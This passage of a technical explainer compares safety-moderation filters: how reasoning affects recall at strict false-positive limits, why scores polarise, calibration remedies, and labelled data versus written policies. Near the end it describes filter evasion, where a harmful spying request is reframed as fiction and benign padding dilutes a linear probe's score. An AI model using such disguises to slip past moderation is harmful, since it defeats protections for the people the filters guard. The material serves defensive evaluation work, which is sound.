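| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
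| Qwen2.5 32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 57.8% | 62.5% |

Reasoning lowers recall in every row, and in six of the nine the loss is larger at the stricter limit. For the three models built to reason, it lowers recall by 18 to 24 points at 1% false positives. QwQ's result depends on the prompt. When the prompt also asked the model to state its confidence, its recall with reasoning rose to 16.8%, while recall without reasoning barely changed, at 30.6%.

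The fine-tuned filter provides the cleanest comparison because the same trained model runs in both modes. At a false-alarm limit of 1% on the million-message stream, it would catch 400 harmful messages without reasoning and 138 with it, and block 9,990 harmless messages either way. At a limit of 0.1%, it would catch 198 without reasoning and 37 with it, with 999 false alarms in each case. The filter does better without reasoning even though it was trained only to explain before answering. Its AUC is also higher without reasoning, 0.884 against 0.855, so it ranks messages better in that mode even though its accuracy at the default threshold is lower.

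Fine-tuning moved accuracy and recall at a 1% false-positive rate in opposite directions, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change in recall. With reasoning, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy by 2.9 points but cut its recall from 29.5% to 13.8%. Without reasoning, the same training lowered accuracy but raised recall from 31.8% to 40.0%.

Although reasoning lowered recall on average, Qwen2.5 14B had higher recall with reasoning on three of the nine sets, and K2-Think caught 41% of the harmful requests in AegisSafetyTest with reasoning and 28% without. Chegini and colleagues changed "Can Hurt Recall" in the study's title to "Hurts Recall" when they published it at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, but the earlier wording fits the individual results better.

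Some of the test sets are also small. XSTest has fewer than 400 harmless responses, so a 1% limit allows only three false alarms. The fine-tuned filter's recall on XSTest was 0% with reasoning and 78% without, but confidently flagging a handful of harmless responses as harmful is enough to reduce recall to zero.

The researchers set a separate threshold for each test set using its own labels, which no operator can do with live traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot requests. With the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless requests from a different collection. To flag only 1% of the second collection, they needed thresholds that flagged just 0.2% to 0.5% of the first. An operator who wants to be sure of staying under 1% may therefore have to aim for a much lower rate, at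 which reasoning lowers the fine-tuned filter's recall even more.

### How a harmless message reaches 99%

To see where the extreme scores come from, Chegini and colleagues tracked the probability of "Unsafe" as the models reasoned. After each token of the chain of thought, they cut the text off, added the words that introduce the verdict, and read the probability.

The Llama 8B model without fine-tuning initially gave one harmless ToxicChat message a 9% probability of being unsafe, low enough for almost any sensible threshold to let it through. As the reasoning went on, the probability rose to 99%. Avoiding a false alarm would then have required a threshold above 99%, which would also let through every harmful message that scored below it.

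This probably happens because a language model builds on what it has already written. Once its chain of reasoning mentions a possible danger, the next sentence is more likely to develop that danger than to dismiss it. By the end, the verdict word only has to match the chain's conclusion. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) ran into the same problem in measuring how close language-model judges had come to choosing a different verdict.

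The final score therefore measures how clearly the chain stated its conclusion much better than it measures how strong the case for that conclusion was. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned filter's scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for messages it got wrong. Without reasoning, many more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the filter's mistakes tended to be in that range.

Chegini and colleagues averaged the probability of "Unsafe" over the harmless messages that a model ended up flagging. In each model they examined this way, the average rose steadily as the model reasoned. Part of that rise is a selection effect, since a message enters the average only if its final score was high. For the untrained Llama 8B, reasoning removed far more false alarms than it created. Comparing recall with and without reasoning gives better evidence that reasoning hurts detection, because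 the comparison includes every message.

### Why rescaling can't repair the scores

An invented example with five messages shows how much a ranking can lose.

| Message | Correct label | Direct score | Score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| B | Harmful | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| C | Harmful | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| D | Harmless | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| E | Harmless | 0.10 | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both sets of scores flag A, B, C and D, so they have the same accuracy (80%) and the same F1. Now suppose the operator must not block any harmless message. With the direct scores, a threshold of 0.60 catches all three harmful messages and lets D through. With the scores after reasoning, any threshold that catches A also blocks D, so the filter can't block anything and its recall is zero.

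The usual remedy for overconfident scores is to rescale them with a formula fitted to labelled examples. As Na points out, this does not change recall at a fixed false positive rate, which depends only on how the scores rank the messages. A formula that turns every 1.00 into 0.80 might make the scores more accurate as probabilities, but the four messages would still be tied. If the scores differ slightly but are in the wrong order, with D at 0.998 and A at 0.995, any formula that preserves order will leave D on top.

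*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of scientific question answering, uses the term "polarisation" for this collapse of scores to the extremes. The term distinguishes it from ordinary overconfidence, which rescaling can correct.

Some scores tie only because of rounding. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which uses language models to verify information for AI agents, recorded the difference between the logarithms of the "yes" and "no" probabilities to separate scores that would otherwise all look like 1.0. An operator can recover those lost digits with little effort, but they may not put the messages in a useful order. For two of the model families, the scores were still so close to all-or-nothing that the study dropped threshold tuning and used the plain verdicts.

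### Similar F1, very different recall

Na found an even larger gap between LeanGuard, the small encoder, and a GuardReasoner filter. At 1% false positives, the encoder caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning filter caught 10.1%. On the stream, the encoder would catch 448 harmful messages and the reasoning filter 101. Yet the average F1 scores of LeanGuard and GuardReasoner 1B are within a point of each other. This result closely fits the third prediction, that overconfidence would hurt reasoning models most at strict thresholds, even where F1 was similar.

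As with the F1 scores, differences in architecture and pretraining may explain part of Na's gap. Chegini and colleagues' on-off comparison doesn't have this problem. The two studies also share training data and many of the test sets, so the second is less independent than a full replication would be.

In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, also by Na, 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning filter for text and images were at zero or one. At the 1% false-alarm limit, the filter kept only about a tenth of its recall. The label-only filter in the same study had usable intermediate scores. Setting aside the half of the cases with the least certain scores reduced its error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%.

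However, skipping the reasoning doesn't guarantee reliable scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counted how often safety filters were wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, which classifies directly, was among the most accurate filters but made noticeably more of these errors than the study's own model. An operator has to check any filter's scores near the intended threshold, whether or not the filter reasons.

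### An exception: checking answers against a document

Chegini and colleagues also tested hallucination detection, in which a model reads a document, a question and an answer, and decides whether the document supports the answer. A false positive is a supported answer that the model flags as unsupported. At a 1% false positive rate on CovidQA, a set of questions about the coronavirus, QwQ caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it.

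QwQ's scores after reasoning could be just as extreme on CovidQA as on the safety sets, but very few of its confident verdicts on CovidQA were wrong. At the default threshold, it caught 92% of the unsupported answers and flagged only 2.4% of the supported ones, so it needed only a small adjustment to reach the 1% limit. On the safety sets, it flagged an average of 17.3% of harmless items at the default threshold, so meeting the limit meant eliminating most of those false alarms.

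On XSTest, QwQ flagged 5.2% of the harmless responses at the default threshold. With reasoning, its recall fell sharply, from 92.3% at a 3% false-positive rate to 25.6% at 1%. Without reasoning, recall fell only from 96.2% to 91.0% between the same two rates.

Reasoning may have led to so few mistakes on CovidQA because a model can compare each claim in an answer with a sentence in the document. But the advantage didn't extend to PubMedQA, a similar task that covers medical research. When QwQ reasoned, it flagged 27.6% of the supported answers there at the default threshold. Its recall at 1% false positives was 23.6% with reasoning and 54.0% without. Across all six hallucination sets, average recall was 39.2% with reasoning and 51.8% without.

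Reasoning did not help every model on CovidQA. Lynx, a hallucination detector fine-tuned for this task, did better without reasoning at both model sizes. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 57.4% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 68.8% without.

### Remedies that keep the model as it is

Chegini and colleagues' simplest remedy was to run a model in both modes and average the two scores. In the five-message example, the averages for A to E would be 0.96, 0.905, 0.82, 0.775 and 0.05. The direct scores break the ties, and a threshold of 0.80 again separates the harmful messages from D. On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ's recall to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone.

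Averaging helped less on safety. For the five ordinary language models, the averaged scores gave recall between 3.1 points lower and 1.3 points higher than the direct answers alone. Averaging thus recovers most of the recall lost to reasoning, but the operator has to generate a full chain of thought to get roughly the recall that the direct answer gives with much less computation.

Another remedy is to demand more certainty in the prompt, as Chegini and colleagues did by telling the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction probably works because it applies before the model reaches a conclusion, so some doubtful chains of reasoning end in "safe" instead of a confident "unsafe". Answering without reasoning improved less but still performed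 better overall.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worse than reading its verdict probabilities. With reasoning, QwQ's recall at 1% false positives was 15.5% from the stated numbers and 16.8% from the verdict probabilities under the same prompt. Without reasoning, it was 10.0% and 30.6%. Recall from the stated numbers with reasoning was zero on four of the nine sets. Models tend to give one of a few round numbers, which also creates ties. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) left bare yes-or-no answers out of its main comparisons because they discard most of the ranking information.

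### Sampling several chains

Since one chain commits the model to one conclusion, an operator could generate several and average their scores. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), at Meta, tested this in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. If *s*ᵢ is the score after the *i*-th chain, the combined score is

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*.

With enough chains, the average across them approaches the probability that the model would assign to "harmful" before committing to any one line of reasoning. A message judged harmful in 19 of 20 chains would score about 0.95, and one judged harmful in all 20 would score about 1.

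The method moved some scores away from the extremes, but the gains were small. On one of Meta's moderation tasks, recall at 90% precision rose by 0.05 with four chains and did not rise further with 32. A single chain sampled with some randomness already gained 0.03 over the model's most likely chain, so averaging contributed very little.

Averaging can't help much when the chains agree. In Na's test of the filter for text and images, two chains for the same text item gave different verdicts only 2.5% of the time. When one chain in five dissents, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, so an average of 2.5% means that at most about 6% of the items had any dissent among five chains. Averaging would leave the rest tied or nearly tied. More samples can also worsen calibration. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which had models compare chatbot responses, most models were best calibrated at about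 ten runs, and further runs tended to make them overconfident.

A different prompt in the Meta study raised recall much more. It had the model give a first decision, answer several narrower questions (such as whether the content included a web address), and then give a final decision. Recall at 90% precision rose from 0.05 to 0.59 on another of the tasks. The result comes from one task, and Liu, Lu and colleagues did not compare it with a model that answers directly. Precision also depends on the base rate. If half the items were harmful, 59% recall at 90% precision would mean a false positive rate of about 6.6%, far above a 1% limit.

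### Training the score itself

The remaining option is to change what the model learns. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that the standard way of training reasoning models encourages extreme scores. Suppose that 70% of messages of a certain kind are harmful and the model answers "harmful" with probability *u*. If training rewards only correct answers, the expected reward is

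0.7*u* + 0.3(1 − *u*) = 0.3 + 0.4*u*,

which is highest when *u* is 1. Claiming certainty is the best strategy even though the model would be wrong 30% of the time. Under the Brier score, as in the example of the prisoners' files, the best choice is the true rate, 0.7.

Gao and colleagues therefore had models write a chain of thought, read the probabilities of the possible answers, and applied the Brier score to them. They scored each chain separately because a deployed model usually writes only one, and scoring an average would let errors in different chains cancel out. On difficult multiple-choice questions, models trained by the standard method gave at least 99% confidence to between 61% and 69% of their wrong answers. The new method reduced this to between 0.3% and 1.2%.

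The ranking improved as well. Gao and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold that reliably kept errors among accepted answers to 20%. They found one in 10 of 12 training runs with the new method and in none with the standard one. On three of the four models, the new method also let the operator accept more answers at that error rate than training the model to answer directly did. Polarisation therefore seems to depend at least partly on how a model was trained. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* also supports this, since DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had less polarised scores than gpt-oss and Magistral, although all four reason.

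The models in these experiments had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and none of the tasks was moderation. The closest was a yes-or-no task, checking whether a proposed answer to a maths problem was correct. On that task, the new method improved the smaller model's ranking but lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points, and it made no clear difference to the larger model. An operator with a strict limit on false positives might accept the lower accuracy in exchange for better ranking, because the accuracy was measured at the default threshold, which the operator's filter would not use.

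## When do labelled examples beat a written policy?

A developer decides whether a filter reasons, and also whether it learns what counts as harmful from thousands of labelled messages or from a written policy. The first prediction was that labelled messages should work better when they are plentiful and the rule stays the same. The fourth was that a written policy should work better when the rule is new or has just changed.

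### What labels and policies convey

Labels record decisions but not the reasons for them. If a forum's moderators tolerate swearing in jokes but remove it in arguments, a classifier can learn this habit from their past decisions even if nobody wrote it down. But if every removed post about a certain medicine also contains a web link, the labels don't show whether the rule forbids the medicine, the link or the combination. A classifier also learns nothing about forms of abuse that don't appear in the data.

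A policy can cover unseen cases and list exceptions. Its weakness is vague wording. A rule against being "rude or hostile" doesn't specify how rude is too rude, so a model given only the policy has to rely on the general idea of rudeness it learned in training.

Labelled examples can help when a rule's wording doesn't make clear what it covers. In the Reddit community r/changemyview, people invite others to argue against their opinions and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. A rule forbids misusing the award. An outsider who reads it might not guess that it covers a comment like "!delta rip", but moderators removed such comments, and small models trained on their decisions learned to flag similar ones. The models also flagged some that moderators had left up. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) thought these comments broke the rule and the moderators had probably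 missed them.

### OpenAI's policy-reading models

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) examines how well models classify text when given only a written policy. In the harder of its two tests, each model received several policies at once and had to classify a text under all of them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The other test measured F1 on two public datasets. OpenAI modelled gpt-oss-safeguard on its internal tool, Safety Reasoner. The gpt-oss models lack gpt-oss-safeguard's extra training in applying policies.

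| Model | Correct on all policies | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The first column understates accuracy on individual policies, because it counts a model as correct only when it is right on all of them. If a model is right on each policy with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it is right on all *k* policies with probability *p*ᵏ. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies, but under this assumption a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy if there were five, or 93% if there were ten.

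Training models to apply policies raised scores on this test by 11 to 14 points, but raised F1 on the public datasets by only 3 to 4. Models therefore seem able to learn how to follow an unfamiliar policy, and they learn this partly from labels made under other policies.

None of the six models is a conventional classifier. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than its reasoning model, but it gives no numbers and doesn't name the tasks. It recommends such classifiers for "more complex risks", while its announcement recommends the reasoning model for highly nuanced domains that are difficult for smaller classifiers. Both recommendations could be right if the choice depends on how many labels are available, since a complicated domain needs more of them.

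In a rough comparison across studies, the Llama model that Sreedhar and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix labels scored 72.4 on OpenAI's moderation set and 71.7 on ToxicChat, about 8 to 10 points below gpt-oss-safeguard. But its labels followed a different definition of harm, while OpenAI gave its models the company's own policies for the moderation set, one of which was adapted to account for later changes. OpenAI's models are also much larger in total parameters, though not in the number used per token. The comparison suggests that a suitable written policy can be more useful than many labels made under a different policy, but it doesn't show how the written policy would compare with labels made under the same one.

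### Fifteen Reddit communities

Zhan and colleagues ran that test on decisions by Reddit moderators. They sampled 10,000 comments from each of 15 popular communities. Moderators had removed half of these comments between May 2016 and February 2017. For each community, the researchers fine-tuned three models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on 8,000 comments and tested them on the other 2,000. They compared these models with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Cohere's 104-billion-parameter Command R+, none of which they fine-tuned.

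Every model received the comment, the one before it and the community's rules, and had to answer "True" or "False". None wrote out reasoning, so the small models' main advantage was having learned from labels. The table gives averages over the 15 communities. Half of the test comments had been removed, so the false positive rate equals 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
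|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, fine-tuned | 77.9% | 77.7% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 77.2% | 77.5% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 72.5% | 71.5% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.8% | 44.7% | 13% |

The fine-tuned models catch far more of the removed comments, but they also flag more of the acceptable ones, so part of their lead in recall comes from a lower threshold. To check how much, Zhan and colleagues compared AUCs on the two communities where the small models had done best and worst. With 1% of comments deserving removal, Mistral NeMo's AUC averaged 0.79 and GPT-4o's 0.70, which suggests that the fine-tuned model is also better at separating removed from acceptable comments.

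Neither model is accurate enough to remove comments by itself. Suppose 5% of comments break the rules, close to an estimate for Reddit cited by Zhan and colleagues. Out of 10,000 comments, Mistral NeMo would flag 389 of the 500 that break the rules, along with about 2,090 acceptable ones. GPT-4o would flag 224 that break the rules and about 1,240 acceptable ones. In both cases, roughly five out of six flagged comments would be acceptable. Command R+ had a higher average precision, 85.5% on the balanced test. Zhan and colleagues suggest using large models for automatic removal and small ones to select comments for human review.

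The test may have been somewhat unfair to the prompted models. Zhan and colleagues downloaded the rules from Reddit years after the moderators made their decisions, and some communities had probably changed their rules by then. The small models were given the same rules but could learn from the labels to ignore the parts that didn't apply. GPT-4o is also an old model now. It still did worse than the small models when its prompt included two or four labelled comments.

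Labels also have to be consistent to be useful. On r/AskReddit, the fine-tuned models averaged only 60.4% accuracy, despite the usual 8,000 training comments. For Llama and Gemma, the models trained on ten other communities did better there than the one trained on r/AskReddit. The moderators' decisions may have depended on information that wasn't in the comment or its context.

### Moving to another community

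A new community has no labels of its own, so Zhan and colleagues also tested each fine-tuned model on the other communities. They discuss three of these in detail. The last column shows the average for the prompted models, which always had the right community's rules.

| Community | Transferred models, average | Best transferred model | Prompted models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/movies | 68.6% | 80% | 77.4% |
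| r/IAmA | 63.7% | 75% | – |
| r/askscience | 58% | 65% | 53.4% |

The best transferred model beat the best prompted one in all three communities, though by only 0.1 points on r/movies. But the researchers identified the best model from its test results, which a new community couldn't do without labels. A typical transferred model was clearly worse than a typical prompted one on r/movies and somewhat better on r/askscience.

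Similarity in rules was a poor guide for choosing a model from another community. Zhan and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model and target community to see whether models transferred better between communities with similar rules, and found a significant correlation in two of them. At the usual 5% significance level, about two would turn up by chance.

Zhan and colleagues also gave each transferred model the rules of its original community, assuming that the new community had no rules yet. The results therefore show how well the models apply what they learned from labels to a new community, but not whether a trained model could follow new rules if given them.

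### How many labels, and how clean?

A developer starting with no labels may need only a few hundred to overtake a prompted model. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, trained small models on growing numbers of labelled texts in eight general tasks, such as sorting news by topic. The small models needed about 100 labels on average to match the larger ones. The yes-or-no tasks, which are closer to most moderation decisions, needed more. Fine-tuned encoders overtook prompted models after 350 labels in three of them and after 4,250 in the fourth, which involved answering questions about a passage. To stay ahead even when variation between training runs went against them, the encoders needed between 500 and 6,000 labels. None of the prompted models was stronger than GPT-4o mini, so the numbers could be higher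 with today's models.

Beyond a certain point, more labels add little. Na's LeanGuard encoder reached an average F1 of 81.43 when trained on a quarter of the GuardReasoner corpus, or about 32,000 conversations. Adding the other 95,000 or so raised it to 82.90.

The labels don't have to be perfect. Na corrupted a random subset of the training labels and retrained the encoder. In this series of runs, F1 fell from 83.04 with the original labels to 82.16 with 10% corrupted, 81.54 with 20% and 80.56 with 30%.

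A little arithmetic explains why random errors do so little damage. Suppose that a share *q* of messages of some kind are harmful, and someone flips each label with probability η. The share that now carries the label "harmful" is

*q*′ = (1 − η)*q* + η(1 − *q*) = η + (1 − 2η)*q*.

When η, the share of labels flipped, is 30%, a kind of message that is harmful 90% of the time appears harmful 66% of the time, and one that is harmful 20% of the time appears harmful 38% of the time. Both stay on the same side of 50%, and their order doesn't change. As long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, a classifier with enough data should classify messages the same way it would with correct labels.

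Real annotators also make systematic errors. If a team misreads the policy and marks every question about overdoses as harmful, including those from worried parents, the classifier will learn the misreading, and more labels from the same team won't correct it. Na's experiment doesn't cover such errors. It also doesn't include a reasoning filter trained on corrupted labels, so we can't use it to compare how well the two designs tolerate bad labels. It reports F1, which may hide a larger loss of recall at a strict threshold.

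Choosing carefully which messages to label can reduce the number of labels needed. A blog post by joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, summarises a project in which Google Research replaced about 100,000 crowd-sourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels, mostly for cases near the model's decision boundary. After the change, a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts improved by 55% to 65%.

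### Sixteen labels instead of two

Labels can also help with much finer distinctions. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 56,931 sentences from the chains of thought of models that had complied with harmful requests. The task is to sort each sentence into one of 16 categories by its role in the reasoning. A sentence like "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, but as a show of safety if it then helps. The table gives macro-F1 over the 16 categories.

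| Model | Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuned on labels | 0.644 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fine-tuned on labels | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted, with a few examples | 0.562 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted, without examples | 0.510 |
| RoBERTa (encoder) | Fine-tuned on labels | 0.499 |
| BERT (encoder) | Fine-tuned on labels | 0.477 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted, with a few examples | 0.409 |

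The fine-tuned Llama models beat every prompted model, but BERT and RoBERTa, two encoders trained on the same labels, lost to Gemini. These encoders date from 2018 and 2019, and a modern one might do better. Still, the first prediction needs a qualification, because plentiful labels are enough only if the model trained on them can already interpret the text well.

The size of Llama's lead is uncertain, partly because of how Kakkar and colleagues labelled the data. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset using definitions and some of the human examples. The fine-tuned models therefore learned to imitate Claude, and Gemini lost points whenever it disagreed with Claude, even if Gemini was right. Kakkar and colleagues checked that each category was about as common in Claude's labels as in the human ones, but many individual sentences could still have the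 wrong label. The prompted models also seem to have been scored on nearly the whole dataset, and the fine-tuned models only on the part held back from training.

### Do reasoning filters need fewer examples?

Sreedhar and colleagues argue that filters trained on labelled examples need much less data if they reason. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to explain its verdicts, using four random subsets of WildGuardMix at each size. The average F1 on safety benchmarks was 74.6 with 500 examples, 78.0 with 1,000, 82.8 with 2,500 and 84.0 with 5,000. Training on the full dataset gave almost the same score, 84.1.

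However, the experiment didn't include a label-only filter trained on the same small subsets, so it can't show that reasoning reduces the amount of data needed. Na's curve for an encoder without reasoning also flattens well before the end of its data, although its smallest published point is above 5,000 examples. Llama scored 77.4 before any safety training, so the first 1,000 examples added almost nothing. Each example also came with an explanation from DeepSeek-R1, and 5,000 explanations give a filter far more to learn from than 5,000 yes-or-no labels.

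Training repeatedly on the same examples can partly make up for having fewer different ones. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained the filter on a set of 500 examples 50 times over, it reached 82.8. A developer with few examples could try this before paying for more, but again we don't know whether it would work as well without the explanations.

### Following a rule the filter has never seen

Sreedhar and colleagues also tested their filters on two collections of policies that the filters hadn't trained on. One collection covers general safety, bans on financial and tax advice, and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. The other, CoSA, contains policies for special settings, such as a game that allows slurs or a legal office that needs graphic descriptions of crimes. These policies can contradict what the filters learned in training.

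| Filter | Safety and advice policies (F1) | CoSA (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, labels only | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, labels only | 84.4 | 81.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, with reasoning | 83.0 | 83.7 |

Nearly all of Llama's gain comes from CoSA, and the largest improvement, from 72.0 to 86.5, is on the game policy. Sreedhar and colleagues attribute the small gain on the other collection to its overlap with the categories used in training. The CoSA scores varied by about 2 points between runs, so Llama's gain is probably real, but Gemma's could be due to chance. Reasoning also made Gemma much worse at enforcing the ban on tax advice, where its score fell from 87.4 to 74.5.

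Reasoning length mattered more here than on standard benchmarks. When Llama wrote only one sentence of reasoning, it scored 83.7 on CoSA and lost most of the gain. A policy that contradicts a filter's training may take several steps to apply, since the filter has to detect the conflict and override its usual classification.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) deals with rules further from ordinary safety. It mentions a case in which Air Canada had to honour a refund that its chatbot had offered by mistake. No standard list of harms includes refunds, so a filter has to get such a rule from the company's policy. The researchers generated 40,000 policies with conversations that follow or break them, and trained a family of filters on these and on ordinary safety data. The test set has 543 conversations under policies whose rules never appear in the training data.

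| Filter | F1 with reasoning | F1, direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.1 | – |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 22.0 | 51.1 |
| WildGuard | – | 20.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 13.1 |

DynaGuard does almost as well without reasoning, so its benefit comes from having learned to read policies. GuardReasoner does much worse when it reasons. It learned to reason from explanations about a fixed set of harms, which may have led it to treat an unauthorised refund as harmless. A reasoning filter can therefore be as tied to the policy it was trained on as a classifier is.

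Hoover and colleagues also trained Qwen3 4B on the policy data alone, in two ways. Its score rose from 26.7 to 75.9 when it was trained only on labels, and to 75.4 when it was also given explanations for some of the examples and an extra round of reinforcement learning. On WildGuard's safety test, which the policy data didn't cover, the label-only version scored 53.2 and the version trained with explanations scored 68.0. Training with explanations seems to have carried over better to a different kind of content, though the extra round of training may account for some of the difference.

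The fourth prediction therefore holds for filters that read the policy, whether or not they reason. Reasoning helps when a policy contradicts the filter's training, at least for the larger model in Sreedhar and colleagues' study. It helps little with new business rules once a filter has been trained on thousands of other such rules.

Other developers are also training filters to follow changeable policies. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model trained to interpret policies instead of memorising them matched or beat frontier models in seven areas of harm. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks the relevant policy from an editable tree, then judges the content under it. Its safety verdicts were right in 93.7% of 7,033 test cases.

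A filter can score well on a new policy without using it, because most policies forbid many of the same things. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a stricter test for image filters. It pairs each image with two policies that require opposite verdicts, and counts the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. A filter that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it scores 50% on individual items and 0% on pairs.

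Long policies are also harder for filters to apply. Hoover and colleagues found that Qwen3 became less accurate as policies grew from a single rule to more than 40. To get reliable labels for their training data, they had GPT-4o check each conversation against one rule at a time.

### What a policy change costs

Suppose a gaming forum has always removed posts about cheating and now wants to allow them for single-player games. If its filter reads a written policy, a moderator can add a sentence to the policy, and the filter will apply it to the next post. OpenAI reports that it can update policies faster with Safety Reasoner than by retraining a classifier. The forum still needs perhaps one or two hundred labelled posts to check that the new sentence works.

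With a classifier, the forum has to correct its training labels. It already has the posts it needs in its records, because moderators removed them under the old rule. The yes-or-no tasks that Pecher and colleagues studied needed between 350 and 4,250 labels. If the forum needs a similar number and a moderator takes 30 seconds per post, relabelling takes about 3 to 35 hours. Retraining a small model adds little time.

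Collecting labelled examples for a new ban can take much longer. If one post in 1,000 breaks the new rule, a moderator reading posts at random would have to read about 175,000 to find the 175 violations needed for a balanced set of 350. At 30 seconds each, this would take almost 1,500 hours. Searching for likely violations reduces the work, but the labels then cover mainly the violations that somebody thought to search for.

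Putting a few labelled examples in a prompt is a cheaper alternative, but with this method the trouble comes from loosening a rule. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) gave a Llama 3 model examples of spam and negative reviews and tested whether it would also block toxic comments. With enough of these examples, it blocked more than 98% of toxic comments, even though the prompt included no examples of them. That figure covers only toxic comments, and the researchers note elsewhere that the method produces many false positives, so part of this success may come from a general tendency to block.

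Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the model accept toxic comments, as some users might prefer. One or two toxic comments labelled as harmless were enough when the prompt contained few other examples, but the model went back to blocking toxic comments as the number of spam and negative examples grew. Defining toxic text as acceptable made the change more reliable. With that definition and eight relabelled comments, the model accepted about 99% of toxic texts, even with 128 other examples in the prompt. For the gaming forum, this suggests stating the new exception explicitly and adding several examples of it.

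Reasoning filters trained on a fixed policy, such as GuardReasoner, are the hardest to update. Na points out that their developers have to produce new explanations as well as new labels whenever the policy changes. This does not apply to gpt-oss-safeguard.

Prompted models can also change when the policy doesn't. Zhan and colleagues tested two releases of GPT-4o, from May and August 2024, on the same Reddit comments with the same rules. Average recall fell from 55.7% to 44.7%, and the newer release missed 2,166 comments that the older one had caught. An operator that depends on another company's model has to repeat its tests after every update, or use a model whose weights it can keep.

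A model that reads a policy can also label the training data for a classifier. Kakkar and colleagues paid $22.38 to have Claude label their 56,931 sentences, or about 4 cents per hundred. After changing its rule, the gaming forum could use a policy-reading filter straight away, have it label a few thousand old posts, and train a classifier on them. The classifier would learn any consistent misreading of the policy, so moderators would need to check a sample of the labels before training, especially for posts close to the new exception.

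## Which copes better with disguised or unfamiliar content?

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to read his wife's text messages without her noticing. A classifier has probably learned from many similar requests and gives this one a high score for harm. He then asks for a short story in which one character explains the method. The answer could be just as useful to him, but the classifier may give the request a lower score because most requests for fiction in its training data are harmless. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the content a classifier learned from and the content it receives in use.

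A classifier is likely to miss the second request if it has learned surface cues, such as phrases or formats that often accompany harmful requests but don't make them harmful. Length can also hide a request from the basic linear probe, which averages over every token. If the plain request has 20 tokens whose weighted sums average 3, and the constant *b* is 0, the score is σ(3), or 0.95. Adding a story of 380 tokens that average −1 lowers the overall average to (60 − 380)/400 = −0.8 and the score to 0.31. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes struggled with the change from short to long inputs, and designed new ones that handle it.

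### The cost of an unfamiliar source

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured distribution shift using linear probes trained on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Some datasets contained attacks on chatbots, and others harmless text such as office emails. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left one dataset out of training at a time and tested the probe on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. On three other models, it fell by 0.08 to 0.17.

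The probes had probably learned, in part, to recognise the datasets. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so recognising that a prompt came from one of these was enough to label it correctly. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time.

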